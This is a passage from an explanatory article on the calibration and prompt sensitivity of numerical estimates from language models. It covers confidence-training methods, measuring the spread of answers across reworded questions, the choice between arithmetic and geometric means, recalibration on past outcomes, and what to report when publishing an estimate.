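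In an exploratory experiment, having GPT-4o-mini give its best estimate first and then five more in ascending order reduced the gap between success and failure from 13 to 7 points. But in a preregistered test with four other models, neither putting the best estimate first nor using ascending order helped reliably on average, and ascending order widened Qwen3-8B's gap by 4.3 points.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

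Another approach is to change the model itself. Suppressing attention heads reduced anchoring slightly in negotiations, but most work on training aims at calibration. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, had models answer questions and then state a confidence from 0 to 100. If qᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to writing the number i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training minimizes

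the sum of qᵢ × (y − i/100)² over all i.

Suppose the model gives "95" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4. The penalty is 0.6 × 0.9025 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.64 if its answer is wrong and 0.10 if it is right. For questions that the model gets right two thirds of the time, always writing "67" gives an average penalty of 0.22, compared with 0.30 for always writing "95". The model therefore learns to state its actual success rate without being given that rate.

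Training on 2,000 questions reduced Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error from 0.277 to 0.108, averaged over five datasets, four of which it had not trained on. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 0.378 to 0.287. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with Llama's average AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.67.

Later methods build calibration into reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that the usual reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so it does not discourage confident errors. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues that also rewards accurate confidence. One such reward subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, so a wrong answer at 95% loses 0.90 and a wrong answer at 20% loses 0.04. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this to a model's stated confidence in its reasoning. According to *On the Pitfalls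 of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the many variants differ in where the confidence score appears and what target they train it towards. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that had given wrong answers confidently became uncertain when it was wrong.

These results are an improvement, but on a different problem. The penalty compares a stated confidence with the outcome, not with the confidence stated for another version of the question, so a trained model could still give a lower confidence after a sample answer of 30 than after one of 80. Training a model not to do this would require a second penalty for differences between versions. The existing penalty would still be needed, because a model could otherwise avoid all differences by always giving the same number.

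### Measuring the spread between versions

Since no remedy works everywhere, a cautious user can measure how much the answer depends on the question. The procedure starts with one version of the question and changes one feature at a time:

| Feature | Starting version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | hours | minutes |
| Example | neutral placeholder | sample answer with a number |
| Response scale | percentage | "1 in X" |
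| Frame | chance of success | chance of failure |

A probability has no unit, so the first row applies only to quantities such as durations. Testing the four changes one at a time takes five versions (the original plus one per change), or 100 answers at 20 runs each. Testing every combination takes 16 versions and 320 answers, but also shows whether a sample answer matters more on one scale than on another. Each run needs a fresh session, and a plain paraphrase should serve as a control, as in the unit-ratio test.

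After converting all answers to one scale, the user compares two kinds of spread. The spread within versions shows how much the answer varies when nothing changes. The spread between versions shows how far their averages lie apart. Some of that distance is chance, so the part due to the versions themselves is roughly

variance of the version averages − (variance within versions ÷ runs per version).

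In an invented case, a model estimates the risk that a supplier will fail within a year, with 20 runs per version:

| Version | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| Percentage, sample answer of 10% | 5% |
| Percentage, no sample answer | 2% |
| "1 in X", no examples | 1 in 200 |
| "1 in X", after a list of rare events | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose repeated answers to the same version typically differ from their average by a factor of 1.3. The four versions typically differ from their common average by a factor of 5.6, measured on the odds. More runs would make each of the four answers more precise without bringing them closer together. Someone who used only the first version would see 20 similar answers around 5% and might conclude that the estimate was reliable. As with the unit ratio, a general claim about the model would need many different questions.

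### Averaging across wordings

Combining the four answers into one gives a result that depends on how they are averaged. Their arithmetic mean is (5 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 1.9%. Another method converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the four odds (the fourth root of their product), and converts it back to a probability. This gives about 0.85%, less than half as much.

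The choice of mean can change a decision. If the supplier's failure would cost $50 million and a precaution that prevents the loss costs $500,000, the precaution pays for itself when the risk is above 1%. The arithmetic mean is above that threshold and the geometric mean is below it.

The arithmetic mean is appropriate if one of the four answers is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. It depends mostly on the largest answers. If the last answer were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean would hardly move, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.15%. The geometric mean makes more sense if every version measures the same underlying estimate, with errors as likely to multiply the odds as to divide them.

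Neither assumption is safe here. All four answers could be too high, and the errors may not be random, since a sample answer of 10% probably pulls the estimate upwards every time. The result also depends on which versions the user included. Leaving out the list of rare events raises the arithmetic mean to 2.5% and the geometric mean to 1.7%. Averaging is more defensible when the paraphrases differ in arbitrary ways. It is better to drop a version with a known fault, such as a misleading sample answer, than to include it in the average.

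### Recalibration on past outcomes

One might object that none of this matters if past outcomes are available. If a model gave 20% to 200 past events and 24 of them happened, a user can read its future answers of 20% as 12%. This correction would also offset a wording that inflates every answer, so the wording would do no harm.

Recalibration may be the best remedy available when the wording is fixed and there are plenty of similar events. It suits predictions of success on programming tasks, for example, because results arrive within hours. But the correction is specific to the procedure that produced the answers, and good calibration in one format doesn't guarantee it in another. The Llama model that Li and colleagues trained had a calibration error of 0.04 on one dataset when it stated its confidence as a percentage, but 0.16 when it expressed its uncertainty in its own words, which GPT-4o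 then converted to percentages. The conversion may have added to the error, and on a set of maths problems the verbal format did slightly better.

A correction that works for one model can also fail for a later one. GPT-5's estimates of its running time on short tasks were typically six times too long, so dividing them by six would have helped. GPT-6 Astra's estimates on longer tasks were only 1.4 times too long, so dividing them by six would reduce them to about a quarter of the actual time.

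Even after each wording is calibrated separately, two wordings can produce different estimates for the same event. Recalibration also can't recover distinctions missing from the answers. If a model answers 5% for both an 8% risk and a 0.1% risk, any correction will give both the same new number.

Checking small probabilities takes far more outcomes than most users have. If none of 3,000 comparable, independent events happened, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that their average probability is below about 0.1%. No such record can exist for human extinction, a model's rating of its own happiness, or what would have happened under a policy that no one adopted, and none exists yet for forecasts about 2100. In these cases, coherence checks and the spread between versions can expose a problem, but they can't supply the right answer.

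### What to publish with the number

Readers can't judge a model's estimate without knowing how it was produced, so anyone who publishes one should give the model's exact version, the date and the full prompt, including any sample answers or other numbers in it. If the model reasons before answering, the number of reasoning tokens it used is more informative than the reasoning-effort setting. Readers also need to know whether the model could search for published estimates, because it may have repeated one.

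The published result should include the number of versions and runs, the spread between versions and between repeated runs, any refusals or unusable answers, and the method of averaging. For the supplier question, most of this could be reported in one sentence: "In four versions of the question, with 20 runs each, typical answers ranged from 0.1% to 5%, while repeated answers to one version varied by a factor of about 1.3." A publisher who has tested only one version should say that the effect of the wording is unknown.

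To interpret a self-rating, readers also need the definitions of both ends of the scale and the model's ratings on other tasks, since the model may give every task the same number. If outcomes are known, the model's success rate on tasks it gave that rating is more useful than the rating itself.

### When a comparison is safer

Many decisions require only a ranking of answers by reliability. A company that can check only 100 answers needs to find the least reliable ones, and the 0–20 scale may be good enough for that even if its scores are poor probabilities. Li and colleagues tested such a use by sending a model's 100 to 400 least confident answers to GPT-4o for revision. Accuracy was up to 9.3% higher when they selected the answers by the trained model's confidence rather than the original model's.

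Comparisons between estimates are safer than absolute values because a distortion that affects all answers alike leaves their order unchanged. If a percentage scale triples the estimate for every small risk, the largest risk still ranks first. This only works if all the answers come from the same version of the question, since a risk of 2% from one prompt and 1 in 300 from another may differ only because of the format. A ranking can also fail if a scale forces several risks to the same lowest value, or if an anchor appears next to only one of them, so it helps to check whether the order holds in every version.

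When a decision depends on the absolute number, the range of answers may still be enough to settle it. If the precaution against the supplier's failure cost $25,000, it would pay for itself at any risk above 0.05%, and all four answers are higher than that. At $500,000, only two of the four answers are high enough to justify the precaution, so the company would need better evidence about the supplier, such as its accounts.
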